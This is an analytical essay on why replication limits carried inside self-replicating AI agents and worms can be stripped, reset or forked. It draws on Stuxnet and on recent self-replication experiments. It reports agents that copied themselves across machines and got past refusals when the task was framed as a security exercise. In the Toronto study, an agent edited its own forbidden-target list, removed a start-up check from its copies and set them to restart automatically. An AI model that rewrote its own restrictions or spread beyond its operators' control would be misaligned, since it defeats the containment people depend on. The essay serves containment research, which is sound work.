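# Why replication limits carried inside a self-replicating agent can be stripped or reset

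## What a carried replication limit is and how it can fail

A self-replicating agent is a program that sets up working copies of itself, each of which can do the same. Computer worms, which spread from machine to machine over a network, have done this for decades. More recently, researchers have tested whether AI agents can do it too. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, move files and carry out long tasks. A replication limit is any rule meant to restrict how far, how often or how long a self-replicating agent copies itself.

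A carried replication limit is one whose value and check both travel inside the agent. Other limits sit outside it, as when a cloud provider refuses to rent one customer more than ten machines. A carried limit is appealing because it goes wherever the agent goes, including onto machines that the agent's maker cannot reach or does not know about, but it also leaves the agent holding the value and check that are meant to restrain it.

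The most familiar carried limit is a hop count, a number that passes from parent to copy and falls by one at each copying. An agent must not copy itself once its count reaches zero. A generation counter works the same way but counts up from zero to a fixed maximum. A time-to-live is an allowance, in hops or clock time, after which the agent must stop altogether. An expiry date is a time-to-live in clock time. A hop count limits only copying, so an agent whose count has reached zero may still run for years.

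A hop count has three parts:

- the stored value, say a 5 in a file;
- the check, which reads the value before each copying and allows the copying only if the value is above zero;
- the lowering rule, which writes a 4 into the new copy.

The limit works only if the stored number, the check and the lowering rule all work. A stored limit of 5 doesn't restrict copying if nothing checks it, and without the lowering rule every copy starts at 5, so the chain of copies has no end.

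### Why a similar count works for internet packets

Internet packets already carry a similar limit. Each packet contains a number, called "time to live" in version 4 of the Internet Protocol and "hop limit" in version 6. The sender sets it to at most 255. Each router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one, and a router that brings it to zero discards the packet. This keeps packets from circulating forever when misconfigured routers send them in a loop.

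A packet's time-to-live (counted in hops) works because the packet carries the value, while the routers hold the check and the rule that lowers the value. The packet runs no code, so it cannot raise its own number or get past a router that would discard it. By the definition above, time-to-live is not a carried limit, since only one of its three parts is carried.

Even so, the count limits only how far one packet can travel. A computer that receives a packet can copy its contents into a new packet and send that on with a count that starts at its full value. A worm can therefore spread across the internet even when every packet carrying it has a correct count.

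### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent has roughly four components. The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The prompt is the text of the model's instructions, and the memory is the notes and history the agent has kept. All four are data on a disk. A snapshot is a complete saved copy of an agent's state, from which someone can run it again.

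The components differ enormously in size. Weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes, which makes them slow and conspicuous to move. But many agents don't hold their own weights and instead send requests to a model on a company's servers. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* considers OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, distinguish one agent from another. To replicate, such an agent rents a server, installs the public framework, uploads its files and starts the new instance. The essay estimates that these files, even with history and to-do lists included, are less than a millionth the size of a large weights file.

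A carried limit has to be stored somewhere in these components, whether as a sentence in the prompt, a number in memory, a few lines of the harness or a disposition trained into the weights. For an agent that keeps its own notes, memory is the weakest place for the limit, because the agent writes to memory as part of its normal work. The harness is safer only if the agent lacks permission to change it.

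An agent can interfere with a limit by using maintenance functions that are sensible for any long-running software. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, describes a hypothetical agent that pays for its own computing and survives the loss of any one machine. The agent transfers its keys, policies and memory to new instances. It also updates its own code, tests the result and rolls back to an earlier version if performance drops. Together, these functions give an agent everything it needs to escape a counter that it carries.

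### Copying between machines in tests

This applies to real systems only if AI agents can copy themselves. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested this for the research group Palisade in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They placed an agent on one machine and told it to break into a second, obtain login details and install a model there with its harness and prompt. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

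| Model doing the copying | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Weights it copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) | its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) | its own |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. With refusals counted, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 7% of runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so their high scores reflect skill at installing another model rather than copying themselves. Qwen's weights are public, and the Qwen agents did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and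 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next. The experimenters ended the chain after three hops, although the last copy could have continued.

The test conditions were easy. Each target had one planted weakness and none of the usual defences, stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and had the expensive processors that the model needed. The prompt also named the target. In remarks reproduced in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network at every hop would be very noisy. These are good reasons to doubt that the agents would spread far in the wild. They are less relevant to carried limits, for which the important part of the experiment came after the break-in,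 when the agent rebuilt a working system from files.

A limit placed in those files may not survive that rebuilding. Air and colleagues found that the copies differed from one another in their start-up scripts and configuration. In a minority of successful runs, the agent did not send the weights from its own machine but downloaded the same model from Hugging Face, a public repository, which nobody had suggested. A limit trained into the local weights would not have been copied in those runs, even though the agent was not trying to evade anything.

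For most of the later hops, the experimenters also saved a snapshot of a successful copy, loaded it as a new starting point and ran it against another target. The second hop yielded ten working copies and the third comprised 421 runs, so some snapshots must have been run many times. The agents did not save or restore themselves, but the exercise shows that a saved agent resumes work without difficulty.

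In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported experiments on cheaper hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the main test used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices, each with an open debugging port that required no password. A model called GLM-5.2 completed the sequence on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other trial. With 744 billion parameters, GLM-5.2 was far too large for those machines, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one. None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

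*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, adds that Anthropic had removed some security steps from the tests. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, cautioned in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that nobody had independently verified the work. Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, objected to the word "self-replicating". He told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that a worm puts an exact copy of its code on the next machine and starts it, which Anthropic's system did not do.

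Bailey's objection seems right, and it matters for hop counts because they require a parent to pass a number to its copy. When one large model installs all the small models from outside, it is unclear which installation counts as a new generation, or whether the small models have any number to inherit. Palisade's chain of Qwen copies is therefore better evidence about agents to which a hop count could apply.

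### The argument in premises

The case against relying on a carried limit runs as follows.

1. The agent runs the check, or can change the software that runs it.
2. The agent can write to the place where the value is stored.
3. The agent can run a modified copy of itself, or a saved one.
4. Therefore the limit binds only an agent that cannot use these powers, or does not use them.

The limit can fail even if some of the premises are false. An agent that controls the check can bypass the limit however well the value is protected, and an agent that can write to the value can reset it even if the check is secure. An agent that can restore a saved copy needs neither ability, because the old state includes the old value. The designer of a carried limit therefore has to block all three routes.

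Each premise, however, is a claim about a particular system and can be false. A worm with fixed code has only the functions its author gave it, and if none of them rewrites the counter, the counter stays in force until a person changes it. The possible actions of an agent built on a language model are harder to list. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that works out a new attack for each machine it meets. Premise 1 also fails on any machine where the harness runs under an account that the agent has no right to alter. It may hold again on the next machine, where the agent installs the harness and sets the permissions.

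### Stripping, resetting and forking

Stripping a limit means removing the counter or the check that reads it. For example, a harness might contain an instruction to stop if the hop count is zero. If an agent sets up its next copy with a harness that lacks this instruction, it has stripped the limit. The copy may still carry a hop count of zero, but the count no longer stops it from replicating.

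Resetting a limit means returning its counter to an earlier, larger allowance. An agent with a hop count of 0 can open the file that stores the count and change it to 5. It can also restore a snapshot taken when the count was 5, which doesn't require knowing where the count is stored. If a server fails and its operator restores last month's backup, the agent regains last month's allowance.

Forking means running several copies from one snapshot, each with the same remaining allowance. For example, an agent might have one hop left and permission to make three copies. If someone starts its snapshot on ten machines, each of the ten resulting agents has that same allowance, so together they can make thirty copies. Nobody has altered a value, and each counter is correct for its own agent's history, so the check passes every time.

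Cryptography helps with part of this. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, exposes an edited value but not a restored one, because the old value was also validly signed. Presenting an old value as the current one is called replay. A signature does not provide freshness, the assurance that a value is the latest one. Freshness usually requires a monotonic counter, which moves in only one direction and is stored where the agent cannot change it. It also requires a verifier, the party or device that checks the counter before allowing a copy or an action. With both, the agent no longer carries the whole limit, and the verifier does the job that a router does for packets.

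Designers can try to make altering the limit impossible or impractical (tamper-prevention), or they can make alterations detectable afterwards (tamper-evidence). Tamper-evidence is often much easier to achieve, but the extra copies may already exist by the time anyone detects a reset.

### How many copies one reset allows

Suppose, for example, that the original agent has a hop count of five and every agent makes exactly three copies while its count allows.

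| Generation | Hop count | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original) | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 81 |
| 5 | 0 | 243 |

The total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364, and then replication stops. If a single agent of generation five resets its count to five, it can make three copies, those can make nine, and so on up to another 243. This adds 363 agents and almost doubles the population. If all 243 agents of that generation reset once, they can add 243 × 363 = 88,209 agents.

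In general, if each agent makes *b* copies (*b* greater than 1) over *h* hops, the total number of agents is (*b*^(*h*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1). The hop count limits only *h*, the depth of the tree. With ten copies per agent, the same five hops allow 111,111 agents, and with a hundred they allow more than ten billion. If nothing limits the copies per agent, even a hop count of one allows any number of agents, all copied directly from the original. A hop count therefore limits the total only when combined with a limit on copies per agent. If the agent also carries that second limit, the limit can be stripped or reset in the same way. For example, restoring an agent at any level of the tree from a snapshot taken before it made its first copy gives it three unused copies again.

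These totals are upper limits, and real attempts often fail. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. If each agent made three attempts at that rate, it would leave one copy on average, and the expected population after five hops would be six instead of 364. At such rates, failed attempts limit the population far more than the counter does. The counter matters more as copying becomes reliable, and reliability has been rising quickly. On the Palisade task, the success rate of Claude Opus models rose from 6% to 81% between the May 2025 and February 2026 releases.

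### Ability and inclination

An agent that can reset its counter may not do so. Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). They measured only capability, since their prompt ordered the agent to copy itself. The evidence they cite on propensity is mixed and does not directly concern counters. The UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, but Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that over half of the models they tested attempted it when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines.

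The refusals in Palisade's runs roughly indicate how steady a model's inclinations are. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs at the first hop, in none of 114 runs at the second and in 78% at the third. The experimenters could get past refusals by presenting the task as a security exercise. If a replication limit depends on the model's willingness to respect it, whether the model does so may also vary with the wording of the task.

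The limit also has to hold in many agents at once. In the example above, each full tree ends in 243 agents with a count of zero. If each of them resets with probability *p*, and every reset leads to another full tree, then one tree produces 243*p* new trees on average. The population keeps growing, on average, whenever *p* exceeds 1 in 243, or about 0.4%. At 1%, each tree leads to about 2.4 more on average.

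That calculation relies on an average, which may not be informative for copies of one agent. The copies share weights, harness and prompt, so they are likely to act alike in similar situations. Perhaps none of the 243 will ever change its counter. But if some ordinary situation, such as a task that the agent cannot finish within its allowance, leads one copy to write a larger number, it will probably lead many of the others to do the same.

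## Stuxnet: a fixed-code worm with built-in limits

Stuxnet was a computer worm aimed at uranium enrichment at Natanz, Iran. It spread between Windows computers to reach machines running Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program industrial controllers. On a machine attached to the right equipment, it altered the controller's program and hid the change from the plant's operators. An antivirus company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010, about a year after its main versions began to spread. It was reportedly the product of a US government program, according to Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature*.

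Every copy of Stuxnet ran code that its developers had written in advance, including several limits on its own replication. In Computerworld's *Why did Stuxnet worm spread*, Liam O Murchu, who analysed the code for the security company Symantec, said the attackers clearly wanted the worm to stay near where they released it. It still reached about 100,000 computers.

### The limits and the routes they covered

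The broadest limit was an expiry date. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (version 1.4, February 2011), the worm's installer checked the computer's date and quit if it was past 24 June 2012, a date stored in the worm's configuration. Every route of spread ended with the installer running on a new computer, so the limit covered all of them. The worm also checked the date before copying itself to a USB drive, according to *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, an article on security company Kaspersky's Securelist site.

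Accounts differ on what would happen to existing infections after that date. Schneier (2010), in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, wrote that the worm would delete itself. The dossier says only that the worm would not install or copy itself, and O Murchu said in June 2012 that the code would still run. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, told TechNewsWorld that a worm already active in a centrifuge's controller would continue its sabotage.

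The oldest known version, 0.5, had an earlier stop date of 4 July 2009. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it spread only through Step 7 project files, which are folders of engineering work that colleagues share by USB drive or email. Symantec's blog post *Stuxnet 0.5* reports that the company's sensors were still detecting a few dormant copies in such files about three years after that stop date.

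The dossier shows that Stuxnet also kept a counter for each USB drive and deleted its files from a drive once that drive had infected three computers. Other sources describe the limit differently. Computerworld's article presents it as a limit of three PCs. Schneier understood it as a limit on how many more computers the worm would infect after entering a network from a USB stick, and wondered whether a programming mistake had made it fail. But the dossier describes no limit on how many drives one computer could infect, so the counter could work correctly on every drive while the worm spread far beyond three computers.

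A limit of 21 days has caused similar confusion. According to the dossier, the worm copied itself to a USB drive only if the infection was less than 21 days old. The worm stored the time when the infection started, so each newly infected computer apparently began its own 21 days. Computerworld instead applies the limit to spread across a network, and Hot Air's *Stuxnet and the shadow war against Iran's nuclear program* (2010), which reposts a press report, applies it to how long a USB drive could carry the worm.

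The limits in the March 2010 version, which the dossier mainly describes, were as follows.

| Route of spread | Limit of three | Limit of 21 days | Stop date for this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB drives | yes, per drive | yes | 24 June 2012 |
| Flaw in the Windows print spooler | no | no | 1 June 2011 |
| Flaw in the Windows Server service | no | no | 1 January 2030 |
| Shared network folders | no | no | none given |
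| Siemens WinCC database servers | no | no | none given |
| Step 7 project files | no | no | none given |

The installer's own date applied on top of these, which made the 2030 date redundant.

The limit of three restricts copies per drive, and nothing restricts the number of hops from the original. Stuxnet did carry the information needed to count hops, because each copy held a log of every computer in its line of descent. But the dossier describes no check that stopped the worm when the log grew too long.

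### Why the limits stayed in force

Stuxnet had most of the access that an agent would need to escape a limit it carries. It obtained administrator rights on the computers it infected. Its stop date was stored in its configuration, which it routinely rewrote to add an entry for each new infection. It also built fresh copies of itself with the updated settings. A routine that changed the stop date's year from 2012 to 2022 would have needed no additional access.

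Stuxnet's developers did not write a routine for changing its limits. The dossier describes instructions for extending the log and comparing dates, but none for postponing the stop date or skipping the comparison. The worm also could not work out that a later date would help it spread. The limits therefore stayed in force even though nothing would have blocked the worm from changing them. AI worms that can rewrite themselves lack the safeguard of being unable to alter their own limits.

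### How far the worm spread

Symantec began monitoring traffic to the worm's control servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen internet addresses from more than 155 countries. The count left out computers that could not reach those servers, which was a large gap because the worm targeted isolated networks. The Washington Examiner's *Stuxnet Deactivates Itself, Iranians Crow* (2012), citing the Christian Science Monitor, gives a later total of more than 130,000.

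The log inside each copy shows where the infections began. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 samples, which recorded about 12,000 infections, all traceable to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. According to Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*, these 12,000 are only a fraction of the known infections, but they include 1,800 different computer domains, so the worm had spread beyond the five organisations.

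Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from it* (2014) reports that every infection originated outside Natanz, which contradicts earlier stories that the worm had escaped from the plant.

### Counts that start afresh on each carrier

Three of the ten initial infections came from one USB drive. On 11 May 2010 people inserted it into three computers at the same organisation within about five hours. Stuxnet was programmed to delete its files from a drive after three infections, so it should then have deleted them from this one. But each of the three computers could infect other drives, and the count started from zero on each of those drives.

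If every infected computer passed the worm to two drives, and every drive infected its limit of three computers, each computer would lead to six more. Ten initial infections would then lead to 60, 360, 2,160, 12,960 and 77,760 more in five successive rounds. Including the first ten, that makes 93,310 infected computers, without any drive exceeding its limit. These rates are invented, and the real worm also spread by other routes, but the total is of the same order as the real one. If every drive reached its limit, the outbreak would shrink only if fewer than one drive was newly infected for every three infected computers.

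Limiting the total number of copies requires a count that every copy can check, such as one kept on a server that refuses permission after 1,000 installations. Stuxnet could not rely on a server, because its main targets were unlikely to have internet access, so its limits on copying could use only information stored on the infected computer and the drive it might copy itself to.

The counter may still have slowed the spread. The infections Symantec traced form mostly unbranched chains, in which one computer leads to only one other. Symantec attributes this partly to the limit on USB drives but more to the small number of samples, since additional samples would probably have revealed more branches.

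### Routes that the counter did not cover

Even a perfect limit on USB drives would have left the other five routes open. On a local network, an infected computer could try one machine after another without counting how many it had infected. According to the dossier, the worm then moved between organisations through their dealings with partners. The dossier describes the infections beyond the targets as unintended results of using so many methods of spread.

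In the Computerworld article, Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky suggested that the 2009 version had spread only by USB drive and missed its target, so the developers took a risk and made the 2010 version more aggressive. McDonald and colleagues later showed that he was wrong about the USB drives, since the June 2009 version could already spread over networks. The worm's ways of spreading had expanded most between version 0.5, which spread only through project files, and that June version. The March 2010 version mainly improved the worm's ability to start from a USB drive. Schouwenberg's broader idea, that the developers accepted wider spread for a better chance of reaching the target, still fits this history.

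The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the traced infections. The routes available to it cannot fully explain this, because the April 2010 version was almost identical and spread less, even when the attackers released it at the same organisation. Symantec suggests that the March infection may have started in a department with weaker security, or that the samples may be unrepresentative. These figures are therefore not enough to determine how many infections a counter on every route would have prevented.

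### Relying on what the host reports

Unlike a hop count, an expiry date still holds when someone restores an old copy of the program. But Stuxnet took the current date from the clock of the computer it was on, so a wrong clock could shift the limit. If the clock was three years slow, the worm could have gone on installing itself there until June 2015. If someone had set the clock forward to 2013, the worm would not have installed itself even in 2010. These examples follow from the design rather than from any reported case, but Symantec did warn that wrongly set clocks might have distorted the infection times in the log.

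The installer also quit if it found a particular value in the computer's settings. The dossier suggests that the value marked computers that were already infected or that the worm should leave alone. Either way, anyone who knew the value could have protected a computer by adding it.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had anticipated this kind of defence two decades earlier. His worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in November 1988, checked whether a computer already had a copy, to keep copies from piling up. Morris worried that administrators would make their computers falsely report a copy. He therefore programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven, which meant that the check could no longer keep the number of copies down. At that rate, a machine that reported a copy 70 times would receive about ten more. Morris had underestimated how often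 the worm would check the same computer, as the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction noted in 1991, and many machines crashed or became unusable.

### New versions with new dates

Morris weakened his worm's limit before releasing it, but Stuxnet's developers could also change theirs afterwards by compiling new versions. Twelve days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading, they compiled version 1.001, which could spread until June 2012. It infected its first target about 12 hours later. Two more versions followed in March and April 2010, and the April version could copy itself to USB drives until a later date. By then the developers had also restructured the worm so that they could edit more of its settings without rebuilding the whole package.

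Stuxnet's developers could also update existing infections. When two computers infected with the later versions connected over a network, they compared version numbers, and the newer version replaced the older one. The worm could also update itself from a newer copy in a Step 7 project file. Its control servers could send it new code, although Symantec saw no sign that they had. As the dossier describes them, none of these routines checked whether an update extended the stop date, so the worm, which never altered its own limits, would have installed whatever new limits its developers supplied.

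Securelist infers from the dates that the attackers expected to have updated the worm by June 2011 and retired or replaced it by June 2012. By then, other people had largely stopped it. Byres judged that it was almost finished as a spreading worm within a month of its discovery, because antivirus companies quickly learned to detect it. According to the Washington Examiner, all but a few hundred of the infected computers were in quarantine by the week of the stop date. Stuxnet could follow all its limits and still infect 100,000 computers because none of them capped the total, and the attackers could replace any of them in a new release.

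## The 2026 Toronto AI worm: an agent that edited its own restrictions

Stuxnet had the access to change its own limits, but its developers had written no routine for doing so. An agent built on a language model can write such a routine itself. Guan and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Toronto, built a worm around such an agent and released it into an isolated test network. In a June 2026 preprint, they reported that the worm had rewritten restrictions in its own code several times without being asked.

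### The experiment

The test network imitated a company's with 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a lab's servers. They included Linux and Windows systems and devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each. In each of 15 runs, they started one agent on a separate attacking machine and let the worm spread for seven days. The agent had to find a machine's weakness, gain administrator rights, install its code and launch a new copy, which then looked for its own targets.

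The agent used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, that fitted on a single GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models). The researchers did not train the model further, and they have withheld its name to avoid helping anyone build a similar worm. Because the worm did not depend on a company's AI service, no AI company could have stopped it by refusing its requests or closing an account.

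The main runs simplified this part of the design because the lab had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs. The copies sent their requests back through their parents to a shared pool instead of running the model on captured machines. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent administrator access in advance, and it set up both the model and a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that, on average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses per run, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and placed working copies on 20.4. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* reports that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure is probably the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited, since 23.1 divided by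 31.3 is 73.8%.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, and only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Its many copies made up for this, because when one failed to exploit a machine, another could try later.

The researchers numbered generations by hops from the attacking machine. One representative run reached 27 machines in five generations, so a limit of five hops would not have prevented any of its copying. Two of the 15 runs reached a seventh generation. The published description includes no limit on generations, but it leaves out parts of the harness.

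The network was easy to attack because every machine had a weakness and could reach every other, and none ran security software that would have responded to the attack. Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real company networks are messier and would be harder to spread through. As with Palisade's experiment, this casts doubt on how far the worm would spread outside a lab, but it has less bearing on the edits, which the agent made on machines it already controlled.

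### The two edits

The agent's code contained a list of machines it must not attack, which the researchers used to keep the worm away from machines they might need for debugging and monitoring. Each time the agent chose a target, the code checked the list and made the agent choose again if the target was on it. At various points in the experiments, the agent discovered the list and removed the machine it was planning to attack from it before the list had blocked anything.

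This edit changed the stored value but not the check. The check still ran and correctly found that the target was not on the shortened list. Editing a hop count would get past its check in the same way.

The other restriction was a check that each new copy ran at startup to confirm that it was inside a virtual machine. A fault made the check give the wrong answer on two operating systems, so copies that were inside virtual machines shut down immediately. On several occasions, the parent agent received the error message, traced it to the check, removed the check from the copy and successfully relaunched the copy.

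In this case, the parent agent removed the check from its copy. Hop counts also depend on the parent, which has to write the lower number into each copy. A parent that can repair a copy that won't start can also change the number or check the copy was supposed to inherit.

The researchers made the original agent's code read-only and enforced this from outside the virtual machine, so the first agent could not edit its own files to change its limits. This protection did not extend to the machines the worm captured. The worm had installed the code on those machines itself and had administrator rights there, so its descendants could change their own limits.

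Copies may also inherit an edit. The worm spread by packaging its own code and sending it to the next machine. If a copy shortened the list before packaging its code, its descendants would have started with the shorter list. Guan and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

### Why the agent made the edits

The researchers had not told the worm to improve its own code, although they encouraged it to write short scripts for attacking and copying. They say nothing in its instructions prompted or rewarded removing the check, and Help Net Security also describes the change to the list as unprompted. But the researchers had given the worm the goal of spreading to as many machines as possible, and both restrictions limited its spread.

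Other incidents fit the same explanation. When a certificate problem blocked the agent from downloading software over an encrypted connection, it worked out the cause and switched to an unencrypted one. In two runs, without being instructed to, it set up a copy to restart automatically after being stopped. Automatic restarts would weaken a time-to-live that only shut down the running agent, because the machine would start the agent again. Code that the agent had not removed would have to check an expiry date at every start.

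The removal of the start-up check is the easier edit to defend. The check was malfunctioning, and the condition it was supposed to confirm was true. A human engineer might well have disabled a faulty test that was stopping a program from starting. The incident is therefore limited evidence of how an agent would treat a working check, since an agent might remove a broken restriction and still obey one that works.

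This excuse does not apply to the list, which was working as intended when the agent changed it. It is less clear whether the agent could tell that the list mattered. The account of the incident does not mention an instruction to leave it alone or a note explaining its purpose. An agent might mistake an unexplained list of excluded addresses for an outdated setting, and it might respond differently to a clearly labelled limit.

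The preprint also gives no rate for either edit. It describes them in an appendix of notable anecdotes, with phrases such as "several occasions". The 15 main runs produced about 306 copies (15 × 20.4), but that total can't be used to calculate how often copies removed the start-up check, because the researchers place those removals in early experiments, which may not be among the 15 runs, and because only copies on the affected operating systems encountered the fault. The chance that a given copy would edit a limit is therefore unknown, but even a low rate could matter, as the earlier calculation for a full tree of agents showed.

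### Where enforcement has to sit

Guan and colleagues designed their containment around the rule that enforcement "must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach". A privilege domain is a part of a computer system where a given set of rights applies. The worm sought administrator rights inside each virtual machine, which would let it disable anything else running there, including a firewall, a monitoring program or a software kill switch. A hop count stored on the same machine would be just as vulnerable.

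The virtual machines ran under a hypervisor, the software on the host computer that creates virtual machines and handles their connections to the outside. Administrator rights inside a virtual machine give no rights over the hypervisor. The researchers therefore put their restrictions on the host side:

- a filter blocked all network traffic that they had not explicitly allowed;
- a separate server supplied stored copies of software packages, so that the worm seemed to have internet access;
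- further rules stopped the lab's own servers from sending traffic to the internet.

The agent's forbidden list and the host's filter both restricted which machines the worm could reach, but the agent could not edit the filter. When it removed an entry from its own list, the filter still intercepted the behaviour. The researchers observed no breach of containment in any experiment.

The arrangement resembles the one for internet packets, but it works only if the boundary is sound. The researchers acknowledge that a flaw in the hypervisor could let an agent through, and that giving some virtual machines direct access to a GPU weakened their isolation. After the experiments, they also found a minor gap in the network rules that could have let one-way messages reach a few services on the host. The worm showed skill at attacking applications and operating systems, but not hypervisors. Its failure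 to escape is good evidence that the boundary can contain this agent, but weaker evidence that it would contain a more capable one.

A larger difficulty is that the rule assumes somebody controls a layer outside the agent. In the lab, the researchers owned every host. If the same worm reached a stranger's computer, its makers would have no hypervisor there, and only the owner of the machine or network could enforce a limit from outside. A limit carried inside the worm is most attractive in this situation, although according to the rule it is also least secure there.

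### Interlocks and security boundaries

The faulty start-up check was part of a fourth layer of containment, a service that had to give each copy permission to run. The researchers intended it to prevent anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test network, for example on a researcher's laptop. They say it is not a security boundary, because a malicious person could delete the check from the code.

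An interlock, such as the switch that turns off a microwave oven when its door opens, prevents mistakes by people who aren't trying to defeat it. It works well even though anyone with a screwdriver could disable it. A security boundary has to hold against someone who is trying to get past it. A carried hop count can serve as an interlock, and the WannaCry case below illustrates that an easily removed limit can still be useful. But an agent that treats the limit as a fault to repair will defeat it as effectively as an agent that is trying to escape.

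Two of the permission service's three tests ran inside the agent, including the one that malfunctioned. The third ran on a server, which refused any request from an address outside the test network. A monitoring program on the host also made the service refuse permission if the containment rules were not intact.

The server resembled a verifier in that the agent could not edit its records or decisions. But the agent's own code asked the server for permission and stopped if permission was refused, so anyone who deleted that code could have started the worm without asking. The network filter did not have this weakness, because traffic could not leave a virtual machine without passing through the host. Guan and colleagues describe the agent removing only the faulty test, so the incident is not an example of an agent evading the server. It still shows why moving a hop count to a server would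 not be enough. The server would also need to control something every copy requires, such as rented machines, a secret key or access to the model.

### Checking machines as well as logs

The software that logged the agent's actions was part of the agent's code, so copies could alter it. The researchers do not report that any copy falsified its logs, but they decided that the logs could not count as proof of what the worm had done.

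After each run, a separate script logged in to every machine with credentials the researchers had set up in advance. It looked for running agents and for traces of agents that had stopped. Another test, run from the host side, checked whether the worm had gained administrator rights. The published results are based on agreement between the logs and these inspections.

The inspections are better suited to counting copies than to tracing descent. Finding an agent running on a machine shows that the worm got there, but the researchers reconstructed the sequence of events from the logs. The finding that two runs reached a seventh generation therefore probably depends more on the logs than the average of 20.4 machines does. Similarly, an auditor who found ten copies with a hop count of 2 could not tell whether the count matched their generation or an ancestor had reset it, unless someone outside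 the agent had recorded each copy as it was made.

In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged administrator passwords for the test machines with the worm's code, and the worm used them to spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop all the agents but, despite controlling the whole network, missed one. That agent still had the passwords and started a second wave of copying. This is worrying for replication limits because one surviving agent was enough to rebuild the population. The researchers excluded this run from the main results because of the leaked passwords.

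### How closely the edits resemble a change to a hop count

The worm carried no hop count, so its edits to its own restrictions are evidence only about similar limits. The table compares those restrictions with the carried hop count defined earlier.

| | Forbidden list | Start-up check | Carried hop count |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | which machines the agent attacks | whether a new copy runs | how many generations can follow |
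| Where the check runs | in the agent's code | in the new copy's code | in the agent's code |
| Working properly? | yes | no, on some systems | assumed |
| What the agent changed | the stored list | the check | untested |

The three limits are alike in the ways that determine whether an agent can change them, because all are ordinary data or code on a machine the agent controls. Finding and editing a number is no harder than finding and editing a list, which the Toronto agent did with a model small enough to run on one GPU. Designers should therefore assume that a capable agent with administrator rights can strip or reset a hop count it carries.

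The agent might not treat a hop count the same way. The faulty check produced an unexpected error, whereas a hop count that reaches zero gives a clear reason for refusing a copy, and a model might respect a limit that it recognises as deliberate. The Toronto agent was also part of a worm built to break into machines and spread, so its behaviour may be weak evidence about agents with harmless goals. However, a later section covers agents that changed their own time limits during ordinary tasks.

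The worm carried counters of another kind. Its memory counted repeated attempts against the same machine or weakness, and its harness capped the number of steps in each phase of an attack. The researchers report no case of the agent changing these numbers. This is only weak evidence that counters are safer than lists, because running out of steps usually sent the agent to another phase or target. A hop count of zero would block its main goal and give it a stronger reason to tamper with the count.

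The worm's installation process suggests how a hop count might fail even if the model doesn't try to evade it. At first the model made frequent errors when setting up new copies, so the researchers gave it tools that packaged the code, installed the necessary software and launched the copy. With these tools it succeeded on 88% of the machines it had exploited. A designer could make such a tool lower the hop count for each new copy, and this would work whenever the tool did. But when the tool failed, the model completed the installation itself. The count would then be lowered only if the model included that step.

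### The state of direct evidence

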